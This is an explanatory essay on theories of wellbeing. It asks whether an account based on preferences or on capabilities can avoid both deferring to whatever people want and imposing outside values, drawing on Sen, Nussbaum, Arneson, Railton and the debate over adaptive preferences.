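# Preferences, paternalism and the capabilities list: can an account of wellbeing avoid both deferring to whatever people want and imposing outside values?

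## What is the dilemma, and who stated it?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Economists more often call it "welfare". A theory of wellbeing identifies what is good for a person in itself, which might be pleasure, friendship or knowledge, and leaves out things that are merely useful for getting it, such as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this kind of value from moral value using the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but that leaves open whether giving it was good for the giver.

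Philosophers disagree about how far a person's wellbeing depends on what she wants. Suppose an aid agency counts literacy as part of a good life and meets a woman who cannot read and has no wish to. If literacy is good for her only when she wants it, the agency could drop its list of goods and ask people what they want. But if literacy is good for her regardless, the agency seems to measure her life by somebody else's values. The problem is most acute for the capability approach, a way of assessing how people fare that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in 1979. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later turned it into a list of things every state should guarantee.

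### The main theories of wellbeing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this classification but concedes that it has become standard.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, measured the value of a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with a soul waiting to be born, who can choose either eighty years of rich human life or the life of an oyster, with faint pleasures that last as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, but many people say they would refuse it however long it lasted.

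Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists usually call this preference satisfaction. Some versions count her actual wants, while others count only idealised preferences, the ones she would have if she were informed and reasoning well. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionism, as a theory of wellbeing, ties a person's good to the development of human capacities, which offers a reason why some things belong on the list and others don't. In politics, perfectionism means favouring one conception of the good life over others, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

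A cruder division, between subjective and objective theories, matters more for the dilemma. On a subjective theory, something is good for a person only because of her own attitudes, such as her desires or values, while on an objective theory, some things are good for her whatever her attitudes. Hedonism could be either, depending on what pleasure is. It is subjective if pleasures are just the experiences that people want to continue, and objective if pleasure is a kind of sensation, which is then good for a person whether she wants it or not.

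### Functionings and capabilities

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only valuable thing. He described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but has been taught by religion or propaganda to be satisfied. Sen could not believe that such a person is doing well. He also did not want to measure people's lives by their possessions. He compared two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more, but is more undernourished because he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. That man has a lower standard of living even though he is richer.

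Sen proposed looking instead at what people do and are. He called these functionings, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the idea with a bicycle. A person without legs may own a bicycle and enjoy having it, but it still doesn't provide her with transport.

A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. Combinations matter because someone may be able to hold a job or look after her parents, but not both.

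Sen used the example of two equally undernourished people to explain why opportunities matter. One is too poor to eat, while the other could eat but has chosen to fast for religious reasons. Their functionings are the same as far as nourishment goes, but their options differ. Sen saw two ways to account for this difference. An assessor can give some value to the options themselves, with special weight on the life the person actually chose. Or she can describe functionings more finely, so that fasting, which means going without food when one could eat, is a different functioning from starving.

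In *The Capability Approach*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) reduce the approach to two claims: that the freedom to achieve wellbeing is of primary moral importance, and that wellbeing should be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings. Neither claim specifies which capabilities count. They therefore describe the approach as a flexible framework more than a precise theory of wellbeing, whereas *Preferences versus opportunities*, a paper on welfare economics, classifies Nussbaum's version as an objective list theory. The dilemma arises when someone has to say which capabilities matter.

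### Arneson's question

It first came up in an argument about equality. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asked what egalitarians should want to equalise. The political philosopher John Rawls had answered with "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, but Sen objected that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same goods. He suggested equalising basic capabilities instead, such as the ability to move about and meet one's nutritional needs.

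Richard Arneson, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, agreed with the objection to Rawls but rejected the replacement. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), he argued that egalitarians should equalise people's opportunities for welfare, and he defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. He restricted these to what a person wants for her own sake, weighted by how much each thing matters to her. He also idealised them, counting the preferences she would have after thorough, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning.

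Arneson's challenge to Sen starts from the number of capabilities a person can have or lack, such as being able to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk. Arneson had no desire to do either and never expected to, so he thought he was no better or worse off for being able to. Presumably only a small subset of capabilities matters. Suppose a person has "a capability that she herself values at naught with full deliberative rationality". Arneson asked on what grounds anyone could call it valuable. If the grounds are her own preferences, Sen's view becomes the same as Arneson's. If they are something else, Sen's view relies on a perfectionist doctrine that nobody had specified or defended, and that Arneson thought indefensible. He conceded in a note, however, that a preference theory might need a perfectionist supplement of its own.

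In the clause about deliberation, Arneson stipulates that the woman knows everything relevant and still does not care about the capability, so one cannot reply that she would care if she knew more. The comic examples are weaker than they seem. They show that someone must select which capabilities to list, but nobody would put the dog on a list of important capabilities, and a person who selects health and literacy on grounds other than preference can agree that the restaurant in Omsk is worthless to Arneson.

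Valuing a capability also differs from wanting to use it. Sen's religious man does not want to eat, but he may well care that he could, since without that option he would not be fasting. So he is not an example of what Arneson had in mind. The hard case is a person who has thought carefully about an option and would not mind losing it.

### Nussbaum's two extremes

Nussbaum's version of the dilemma, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), concerns politics. She wanted principles that a constitution could guarantee to every citizen, and asked how far they may depart from what people currently prefer. She described two positions, found both unsatisfactory, and placed her own between them.

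Subjective welfarism, as Nussbaum calls it, holds that all existing preferences are on a par for political purposes, and that society should choose by adding them up in some way. Nussbaum thinks its supporters have a good motive, since they want to respect people and their actual choices and are reluctant to impose anything alien on them. But the view gives them no grounds to criticize an unjust institution that its victims have accepted. Jayamma, one of the women Nussbaum interviewed in India, did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and did not complain because she took this to be how things were. If existing preferences settle the matter, this arrangement should continue.

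Nussbaum uses the name platonism, without insisting that Plato held the view, for the position that people's wants are basically irrelevant to what is good. A platonist needs an independent argument for a thing's value and, given one, may depart as far as she likes from what people actually want. Here too Nussbaum respects the motive, a concern for justice in a world where power and greed often override it, but she objects that platonists care too little about experience. Women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, were glad of the changes that a government consciousness-raising programme had brought and would not have gone back. Nussbaum thinks, as a platonist would not, that this is relevant to whether the changes were good.

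She admits that hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form. The two views also differ slightly from Arneson's two options. Subjective welfarists take preferences as they stand, whereas Arneson corrects them first, so the case of Jayamma does not refute him without further argument. Platonism is a stronger claim than an objective theory needs. Someone can believe that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, and also that her wants matter. Sen made this point in 1979, writing that objective considerations, such as whether someone is hungry or cold, "can count along with a person's tastes".

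### The dilemma as an argument

Combining the two statements gives an argument with six premises.

1. Whatever is good for a person is good for her either because of her own preferences, actual or idealised, or independently of them.
2. If everything good for her is good because of her preferences, then wellbeing is preference satisfaction, and a list of goods is at most a summary of what people tend to want.
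3. To equate wellbeing with preference satisfaction is to defer to whatever people want, including wants that ignorance or deprivation has shaped.
4. If something is good for her independently of her preferences, then it is good for her even when she gives it no weight after full deliberation.
5. To count it in her favour in that case is to measure her life by values that are not hers.
6. To measure her life by values that are not hers is to impose those values on her.

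It follows that any account of wellbeing either defers to whatever people want or imposes outside values. The inference is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid both results has to reject a premise.

The argument is appealing partly because it treats three questions as one. One is what wellbeing is, which premises 1, 2 and 4 address. Another is who may act on a judgement about someone's wellbeing. I may think that a friend is wasting her life on chess without having any right to stop her playing. Premise 6 depends on this second question, because "impose" suggests that somebody does something to the woman, and so far somebody has only formed an opinion about her.

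The remaining question is how to measure wellbeing, and answering it doesn't settle what wellbeing is. Preferences can be evidence of how well someone is doing without being what her wellbeing consists in. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* draws this distinction to defend the stronger view, that wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. Someone who believes in objective goods may therefore still ask people what they want, because she thinks they usually know best. Conversely, Arneson, who held that welfare is preference satisfaction, allowed that governments might have to track people's resources as a rough proxy, because no official could find out what everyone would prefer after ideal deliberation.

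### Perfectionism and paternalism

Critics who say that a list "imposes values" may have either of two objections in mind. One is to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for his own good. Officials who force the man who fasts to eat are being paternalistic. This is hard paternalism if his choice to fast is properly voluntary, and soft if it is not, say because he is delirious or someone has deceived him. The other objection is to perfectionism, which means favouring some lives over others. The man can raise this objection even if officials leave him alone, if they record his undernourishment as a misfortune while he regards it as part of the best life open to him.

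A government can answer the objection that it is paternalistic by offering food without requiring anyone to eat it. Nussbaum relies on this kind of answer when she makes capability the political goal, though she says it avoids the problem only "to some extent". Someone still has to decide which capabilities belong on the list, such as being able to eat well, and which don't, such as being able to trek to the South Pole.

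Sen also narrowed the charge of paternalism. Utilitarians often ask what right anyone has to reject a person's own utility, meaning her happiness, desires or choices. Sen replied that people can desire things they do not value, and can give up desiring things they still value. Setting aside a woman's desires in favour of her own considered valuation therefore does not impose an outside value on her. Paternalism becomes an issue only when someone rejects her assessment of her own life. So it matters whether "preferences" in premise 1 means what she wants or what she judges worth having, since the word can cover both.

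### Where the replies divide

Defenders of idealised preferences reject premise 3. They hold that nobody has to defer to wants based on ignorance, because informed deliberation would remove those wants. It is harder to say whether deliberation would also remove wants shaped by a lifetime of deprivation.

Some philosophers reject premise 2 by adopting a mixed theory, on which a thing is good for a person only if she cares about it and it is worth caring about. On this view, her wellbeing depends on her preferences but is not the same as satisfying them.

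Objective list theorists accept premise 4 and usually attack premise 5. They argue that if health really is good for people, it isn't an outsider's value, just as the fact that smoking causes cancer isn't an outsider's fact. Their opponents answer with the alienation objection, which says that nothing can be good for a person if she doesn't care about it even when she is informed and rational. An objective list theorist can also accept premise 5 and reject premise 6, since a true judgement about what is good for someone does not by itself give anyone the right to interfere with her.

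Nussbaum's emphasis on capability is also meant to counter premise 6. She softens premise 5 by arguing that her list largely agrees with what people would want if they were informed. Sen declines to fix a list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the people concerned must decide which functionings matter, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. This is a better answer to the complaint about philosophers' values than to a woman who objects that her neighbours have outvoted her.

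An index might also offer a practical way around the choice. An index is a rule that turns a person's levels of several goods into one ranking of how well off she is. It could take the goods from a list and weight them by each person's own priorities. Whether any such rule can satisfy both demands is partly a mathematical question.

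## Is a good life one in which people get what they want?

If a good life is one in which a person gets what she wants, we have to decide which of her wants count. The simplest answer is to count whatever she chooses. The most demanding is to count only what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant and had felt what each option is like. Philosophers developed most of the theories in between because a simpler one implied that something was good for a person when it plainly wasn't.

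### Choices

The economist Paul Samuelson treated a person's preferences as nothing more than what their choices reveal. If a woman buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she prefers tea. Some economists then equated being better off with being in a position one has chosen, as D. M. Winch did in *Analytical Welfare Economics* (1971). This makes wellbeing easy to measure, because anyone can record what people buy. But ease of measurement is not evidence that the theory is true, as Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*.

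Choices also need interpreting. A guest who takes a biscuit when there are two on the plate, but refuses when there is only one, looks inconsistent until one learns that she is being polite. Nussbaum argues that an observer can't ask whether someone's choices are consistent without some idea of the aims behind them, which Samuelson's approach leaves out.

A bigger problem is that people knowingly choose against their own interests. Heathwood imagines a man who saves five workers from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto the side track where he is standing. In an everyday case, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one lets the other have it by lying that she is full. She never regrets it. Both people did what they most wanted, in the sense of "want" that goes with choosing, so a revealed preference account counts their sacrifices as gains. If that were right, nobody could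 deliberately give up her own good for someone else's.

### Actual desires

Perhaps desire is what counts, understood as the state of mind behind choices. This view still fails when people are mistaken about what they want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. People can also make the opposite mistake, as when someone has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

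Other desires involve no mistake, but satisfying them still doesn't seem to benefit the person who has them. Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug, along with free supplies for life. Every morning she wakes with a strong desire for an injection and satisfies it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, Parfit has made her life better. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. In another of Parfit's cases, usually called the stranger on the train, you meet a stranger who seems to be fatally ill, strongly want her to be cured, and then forget about her. Much later she recovers, and you never hear of it. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life any better.

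One could handle the case of the stranger by counting only desires about a person's own life. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much, because a devoted fan benefits when her team wins. For the addict, Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which concern a person's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. She may prefer a life without the drug even though it contains fewer satisfied desires. But counting only global desires gets the case of the man on the side track wrong, because he prefers, all things considered, the outcome in which he dies. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime gets his case right, since the dead satisfy no further desires, but gets the addict's wrong.

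*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that the global desire theory is the same as the theory, popular among social scientists, that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, and that no other theory really lets individuals decide what makes their lives go well. This matters for the charge that desire theories defer to people, because a theory that simply adds up satisfied wants can count a woman's life as good even when she thinks that, as a whole, it is going badly. The paper still rejects subjectivism as implausible.

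Heathwood's own solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In one sense a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and in the other only what genuinely attracts her. A man who longs for a walk in the country but goes to sit with a depressed friend wants the visit in the first sense, but in the second he wants only the walk. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts towards wellbeing, and that it needn't be informed. On this view, giving away the pizza is a real sacrifice, and turning on radios does Quinn's man no good. Parfit's addict gains nothing from the drug if she takes it without enthusiasm, but Heathwood accepts that she benefits if she loves it, and compares her to someone who has found a new hobby with no bad side effects. That seems a fair reply to the case as Parfit describes it.

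The proposal can also account for many mistaken desires. The woman's doomed marriage will frustrate many of her later desires, and the person who tries pineapple will want it as soon as he tastes it. But the proposal gives no reason to discount an attraction because of its object or its history. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for him. Heathwood's theory implies the same, and it would also count the delight of someone who has learned to be delighted with very little.

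### Idealised preferences

The most influential theories correct a person's preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi started from "preference autonomy", the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately decide what is good for him. He then distinguished true preferences from manifest ones, which show in behaviour and may involve false beliefs or careless thinking. A person's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

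In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person reflects on the available information, and nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or result from it.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains why definitions like these tend to gain conditions. Facts are no use to a person who can't understand them, so her ideal self must also be able to understand them. Even then she may not know how an experience would affect her. Someone choosing between two films needs to know what watching each would be like for him. So the ideal self must have experienced every life open to the person, and must also be good at working out means to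 ends. She may then be nothing like the actual person. An uneducated labourer's ideal self has learned mathematics and enjoyed proving theorems, and may want to prove another, which has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

Railton avoids this by turning the ideal self into an adviser (*Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003, a collection that includes his 1986 essay *Moral Realism*). Let A be the actual person, and A+ the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his instrumental reasoning. What matters is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but would still want him to want them.

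Arneson adds a second stage of deliberation for the same purpose. A person's first-best preferences are those he would have if ideal deliberation could correct his present ones without difficulty or loss. His second-best preferences take account of how hard his present ones are to change. A man who firmly prefers cheap thrills might have a first-best preference for Shelley's poems, but a friend who wants to give him a good birthday would do better to buy him a jug of wine.

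Railton thinks people can find out what is good for them by trial and error, without an ideal adviser. Lonnie might buy a 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, feel better, and after a few more trips acquire a taste for such drinks when he is ill. Railton expects this process to move people's wants towards their interests, which would explain why they are usually better judges of their own interests than outsiders. He adds that the process is unreliable, and that people can go through life without discovering some of their most basic interests.

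### The trouble with full information

Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could be informed in the way these theories require, as did the philosopher Connie Rosati a year later. Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first. Whole lives raise the same difficulty, because nobody can know unquestioning faith from the inside while remembering a life of doubt.

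Rosati also asked why a person should listen to her ideal self. As Norlin (1995) explained in a review, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who learns what her informed self would want for her might reply that this self, with its extra knowledge and experience, is not really her. The information might even have given it traits she would find repugnant. Rosati was not sure how far this objection goes. She allowed that an ideal self could have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person want a better view of her life. Rosati also argued that people's ideals about what sort of person to be may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting those ideals among their motives.

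Defenders can respond to the objection that full information is impossible by requiring less of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. A patient can compare two treatments without having lived every life open to her. But a theory of what wellbeing is must also cover choices between very different lives, and its defenders may have to accept that some of those lives have no ranking. In 2009, Sobel still thought informed desire was the most plausible account available, though he didn't claim to have answered his own earlier objection.

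Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, poses a trilemma for the adviser account. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. The question is whether ideal David would want him to go to the festival. If we can tell only by already knowing that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we can tell because he already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not the independent fact that Railton promised. If ideal David came to love music only by acquiring information, the actual David, who feels nothing for it, seems to have no reason to go.

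The circularity charge rests on confusing how an observer finds out what is good for David with what makes it good for him. Railton can also accept that David's good depends on his tastes, because he asked only that it not depend on what anyone thinks about it. The third possibility is more awkward and comes close to Rosati's worry. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from a good merely because they didn't know they would like it, which is why parents tell children to try things. This answer works if David would enjoy the festival as he is, but not if he would first have to become a different person.

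### Values and authentic happiness

Another way to rely less on an ideal self is to look at what people value. Someone can crave a cigarette and still care much more about his health. Dale Dorsey's *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012) bases a subjective theory of wellbeing on a person's judgements about what is good for her, once those judgements are coherent. Valerie Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) argues that people live well when they succeed over the long term at the things that matter to them, both emotionally and on reflection. Neither theory treats people as "bags of unscrutinized desires", as Nussbaum complains that economists do.

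On Dorsey's version, for something to be good for me is for me to judge it good for me, so it is unclear what I am judging. Tiberius avoids this problem by treating values as patterns of feeling, desire and judgement, but a woman can have a stable and heartfelt pattern of valuing her own obedience.

Sumner (1996) dropped desire from his account of wellbeing entirely. He argued that desires are about the future and that getting what one wanted can be a disappointment. He identified wellbeing with authentic happiness, meaning that a person is satisfied with her life and that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Whether she meets the information requirement depends largely on her own judgment, since a fact matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. A wife who learns that her husband deceived her may decide that the happy years were worthless or that they were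 happy all the same. Her judgment can't play the same role in the autonomy requirement, because Sumner wanted to rule out satisfaction that comes from indoctrination, and a woman whose upbringing has indoctrinated her can't use the standards it gave her to settle whether it did.

### A smoker

Suppose a man smokes a pack a day and does not want to stop. Judged by his choices and present desires, smoking is good for him. Now suppose he underestimates the risk and would want to stop if he knew how large it was. His informed desire is then to quit. Anyone who took his cigarettes away for that reason would be overriding a desire he would give up if his doctor told him the true risk.

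The smoker may instead know the figures, reason well and still want to smoke. On a theory that requires only correct beliefs and good reasoning, satisfying that preference is good for him. Under full idealisation, what counts is what his ideal self would want for him after also experiencing both futures, including being short of breath at seventy and never having another cigarette. That ideal self may want him to stop. If a doctor forced him to quit for that reason, she would be overriding a man who had made no mistake and lacked only experience that nobody can have in advance.

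The ideal adviser might also be more lenient than the doctor. If the adviser knew that the smoker would try to quit, fail and be miserable, she might want him only to cut down. Heathwood describes a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He would have been better off smoking that month, and an ideal adviser who knew about the aneurysm would have told him so. A real doctor doesn't know such things and has to guess what her patient would want if he knew everything. Her own opinion of smoking can easily influence her guess.

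### Do the corrections bring in outside values?

The doctor's difficulty is practical, but some critics think the theory itself relies on values that don't come from the person. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch compared correcting desires to repairing a watch. It makes sense to change the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Likewise, Enoch saw no reason to correct a person's desires if they are what makes things good for her. Someone who corrects them seems to think there is already a right answer about what is good for her, which her desires should match.

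Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers vary the order and let her cleanse her palate between flavours so that she tastes each one as it is, and they can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. In the same way, an informed desire theorist wants a person to see her options accurately. If she wants something only because she misunderstands it, she in a sense wants the thing she imagines instead. This is a good defence of requiring information and vivid imagination, because it shows that both conditions are procedural, meaning that we can state them without a view about which lives are good.

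Harsanyi and Brandt asked for more than that. Nussbaum says that any procedure we can accept will be "so laden with normative values" that it becomes, in effect, a theory of what is good. Her main evidence is Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice", which he didn't describe further. One of the women she interviewed, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband because she was afraid of him and didn't know how she would survive alone. Another, Jayamma, was used to thinking that men should control the money. Nussbaum argues that to rule out both states of mind, Harsanyi would have to require freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, which would take him far from standard preference theory.

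The two women are not equally good evidence for this. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad even while she put up with it, so a preference theorist can conclude that it was bad for her without assuming anything about her dignity. She stayed out of fear, which may have been well founded. Jayamma's case is harder for the preference theorist, because she did not see her treatment as wrong and more information might not have changed her mind.

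Nussbaum also discusses SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, whose members made videos of poor women doing new and daring things. Women who watched the videos became more confident. She points out that nobody would call it a correction if videos had taught the same women to stay indoors all day, and concludes that we rely on a view about which lessons are good when we call a change a correction. A preference theorist can answer part of this. If the videos show that women like the viewers can become health workers, they correct viewers who believed otherwise. But if a viewer concludes that she deserves as much as her husband, it is much less clear that she has learned a fact in the sense Harsanyi or Brandt would allow.

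Nussbaum finds further problems in Brandt's examples. Brandt thought his therapy would remove people's aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race, because they get these attitudes from their culture rather than from experience. Nussbaum replies that a concern for the poor and a love of free speech may also depend on upbringing, so a method that removed every attitude acquired this way would remove too much. Brandt also expected therapy to cure a rich man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save money. Calling his thrift exaggerated requires some idea of how much thrift is reasonable.

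Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy and malice is weaker evidence. Nussbaum takes it to show that he fundamentally cared about a community of equals. Perhaps he did, but he excluded these preferences from social utility, which leaves open whether a sadist who gets what he wants is better off. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi meant to deny that the sadist is better off.

A similar problem arises for Railton's adviser, the ideal self he calls A+. Shemmer points out that people often want things for others that do them no good, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path. If the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, it wouldn't follow that hard work was good for his actual self. The adviser needs some standard for adjusting his own wants to suit someone in a different position. Benevolence is the obvious one, but being benevolent means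 aiming at another's wellbeing, which the theory was meant to define. Railton could answer that the adviser asks what he would want in his actual self's place, so ordinary concern for himself is enough. That helps with most people, but not with a man whose full knowledge of himself has left him with contempt for his actual self.

Nussbaum's claim is about procedures that we can accept, and a subjectivist may accept more than Nussbaum does. Rawls, for example, accepted that if a man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass, then counting them is what is good for him. A theorist who requires only accurate information and sound reasoning can avoid imposing outside values, provided they also accept whatever people want under those conditions.

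Arneson was not sure that this would be enough. In a footnote to the paper in which he challenged Sen, he wrote that a preference theory seems to need a standard of healthy preference formation "that is not itself preference-based". He didn't explain the point at length, but deliberation alone can't supply this standard because it starts from the concerns a person already has. A child has few settled preferences, and her upbringing will shape many of the ones she later deliberates with, so adults can't rely on her preferences to decide how to raise her. Arneson inferred from the need for such a standard that exercising various capacities might matter for forming preferences well, even if it does nothing to satisfy a person's preferences. Learning to read could then be valuable for a woman who, after full deliberation, still gives it no weight. He therefore thought it would be a mistake to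 dismiss too quickly the possibility he had just challenged Sen to defend.

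## What if people have learned to want too little?

Arneson's worry about how preferences form is most pressing for people who have had very little. Someone who cannot get a thing may stop wanting it, or may never want it if she has never seen a person like herself get it. If her wellbeing consists in getting what she wants, she can be doing well with almost nothing. Philosophers call wants shaped this way adaptive preferences, and many treat them as the main reason to reject subjective theories.

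The objection rests on two claims. The first is that some people prefer a deprived life to a better one, and would still prefer it if they were informed and reasoned well. The second is that getting what they prefer does not make their lives go well. If people had such preferences only because they were uninformed or reasoned badly, the objection would count against theories based on actual desires, but not against theories that first correct desires for those faults.

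### The fox and the grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster described the mechanism in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Without intending or noticing it, the fox stops wanting what he can't have, which spares him frustration. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from changing one's mind through experience. Preferences learned from experience tend to last, whereas adaptive preferences reverse when circumstances do. For example, someone may prefer the city or the country depending on where she lives at the time.

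Elster's definition concerns only how a preference arose, so we can apply it without a view about which things are good. But Nussbaum objects that it condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such ambitions scale them down to what they can achieve. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. These changes follow the fox's pattern, but there is nothing wrong with them. Elster also suggested measuring a person's autonomy by how many things he wants to do but is not free to do. By that measure, a short man who still longs to be a basketball star would count as more autonomous than if he had given up the wish.

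The definition also leaves out many of the people who worry Sen and Nussbaum. The fox had to want the grapes before he could give them up, but a girl whose family raised her to expect no schooling may never have wanted any. Nussbaum concludes that Elster needs an account of what people have a right to expect. With one, he could explain why giving up on political equality is worse than giving up on the opera. But this weakens the case against subjective theories, because critics must now rely on an objective good to identify the examples that were supposed to show such goods exist.

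### Sen's two kinds of neglect

Sen's version of the argument covers lifelong habituation as well as abandoned hopes. He found two faults in measuring wellbeing by happiness or the fulfilment of desires. The first, "physical-condition neglect", is that such measures count hunger or illness only through its effect on a person's state of mind, so someone who is starving but contented can score well. The second, "valuation neglect", is that they leave out the person's own judgement about which kind of life is worth more. She may still hold that judgement after she has lost hope of living that life.

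A subjectivist can accept the complaint that desire theories ignore what people value, and count what people value instead of what they desire, as Dorsey and Tiberius do. The complaint that subjectivists neglect people's physical condition is harder to accommodate. Sen thinks it matters in itself that a person can't get the food he needs, whether or not he is dissatisfied. Many people will agree, but a subjectivist will reply that this merely denies her theory without arguing against it. The case for Sen's view therefore depends on how convincing the examples are.

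### Three cases from India

Nussbaum thinks Vasanti, the woman with the violent husband, had adapted least. She had always wanted the violence to stop, but did not know she had a right not to be abused. She eventually left, and now helps other women report their husbands to the police. Jayamma, the labourer at the brick kiln, had adapted more deeply. Her husband spent his wages on himself, leaving her to support the children and do all the housework, and she did not see this as wrong.

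The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and lived in a village without reliable clean water. Before the government programme arrived, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they washed more often and kept flies off their food, and when Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." They also protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

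The women became more discontented after the programme, so a measure of wellbeing based on contentment with one's circumstances might have recorded the programme as a failure, even though the women had no wish to go back. This is a serious problem for measures of that kind, but less of one for informed-desire theories, under which the wants that count are those the women had after learning about their own health.

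The economist Gary Becker observed that women and members of minorities often invest too little in their own education because they grew up believing that they could not do certain things. Nussbaum, discussing Becker, notes that such a woman's general preference for a flourishing life may be sound, while her preference for little schooling depends on false beliefs about where schooling would lead. Theories that correct for false beliefs can handle cases like this, so the more cases fit this pattern, the less they threaten those theories.

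### Making the best of poor options

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the famous cases fit it. She accuses critics of confusing preference with desire, by which they mean a felt yearning that turns to frustration if unsatisfied. Baber uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A person can have one without feeling anything. For example, Baber is on a diet and has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter, and she no longer craves cheese. But if a treatment let her eat it without gaining weight, she would, and she would be better off.

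On this account, the fox's preferences never changed. He would most like to have the grapes, but if he can't have them, he would rather be calm than pine for them. Once the grapes are out of reach, losing his desire for them moves him from the worst of these three outcomes to the middle one, but he would still be better off with the grapes.

Baber reads Jayamma in the same way. Jayamma would take a better job if anyone offered her one, but nobody will, so she saves herself the distress of resenting it. Vasanti preferred a home with occasional beatings to destitution, and wrongly believed that these were her only options. Her own family took her back, contrary to custom, and she left her husband. The women of Andhra Pradesh learned that improvement was possible. In each case, Baber says, a preference theory can explain why the woman was badly off, because she lacked something better that she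 preferred.

This seems right about Vasanti. It is also hard to believe that the women of Andhra Pradesh would have turned down clean water before the programme. But we cannot tell from their later demands whether the programme revealed a preference they already had or gave them a new one. To find out, someone would have had to offer them the water before the programme began.

Baber's reading of Jayamma is less well supported. She calls it "highly speculative" of Nussbaum to describe what Jayamma thought about her rights, but offers no better evidence of what Jayamma would have chosen. Even if Jayamma would have gladly accepted higher wages, she might not have wanted her husband to share the housework.

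Baber also considers women who appear to endorse their own mistreatment. In one international survey, at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and in Rwanda 96% did. Baber suspects that many of them were reporting the local rules because they knew no others. Attitudes can change quickly. In Nigeria, the share of women who found wife-beating acceptable fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. In another multi-country study, the most consistent predictors of rejecting it were secondary or higher education and household wealth.

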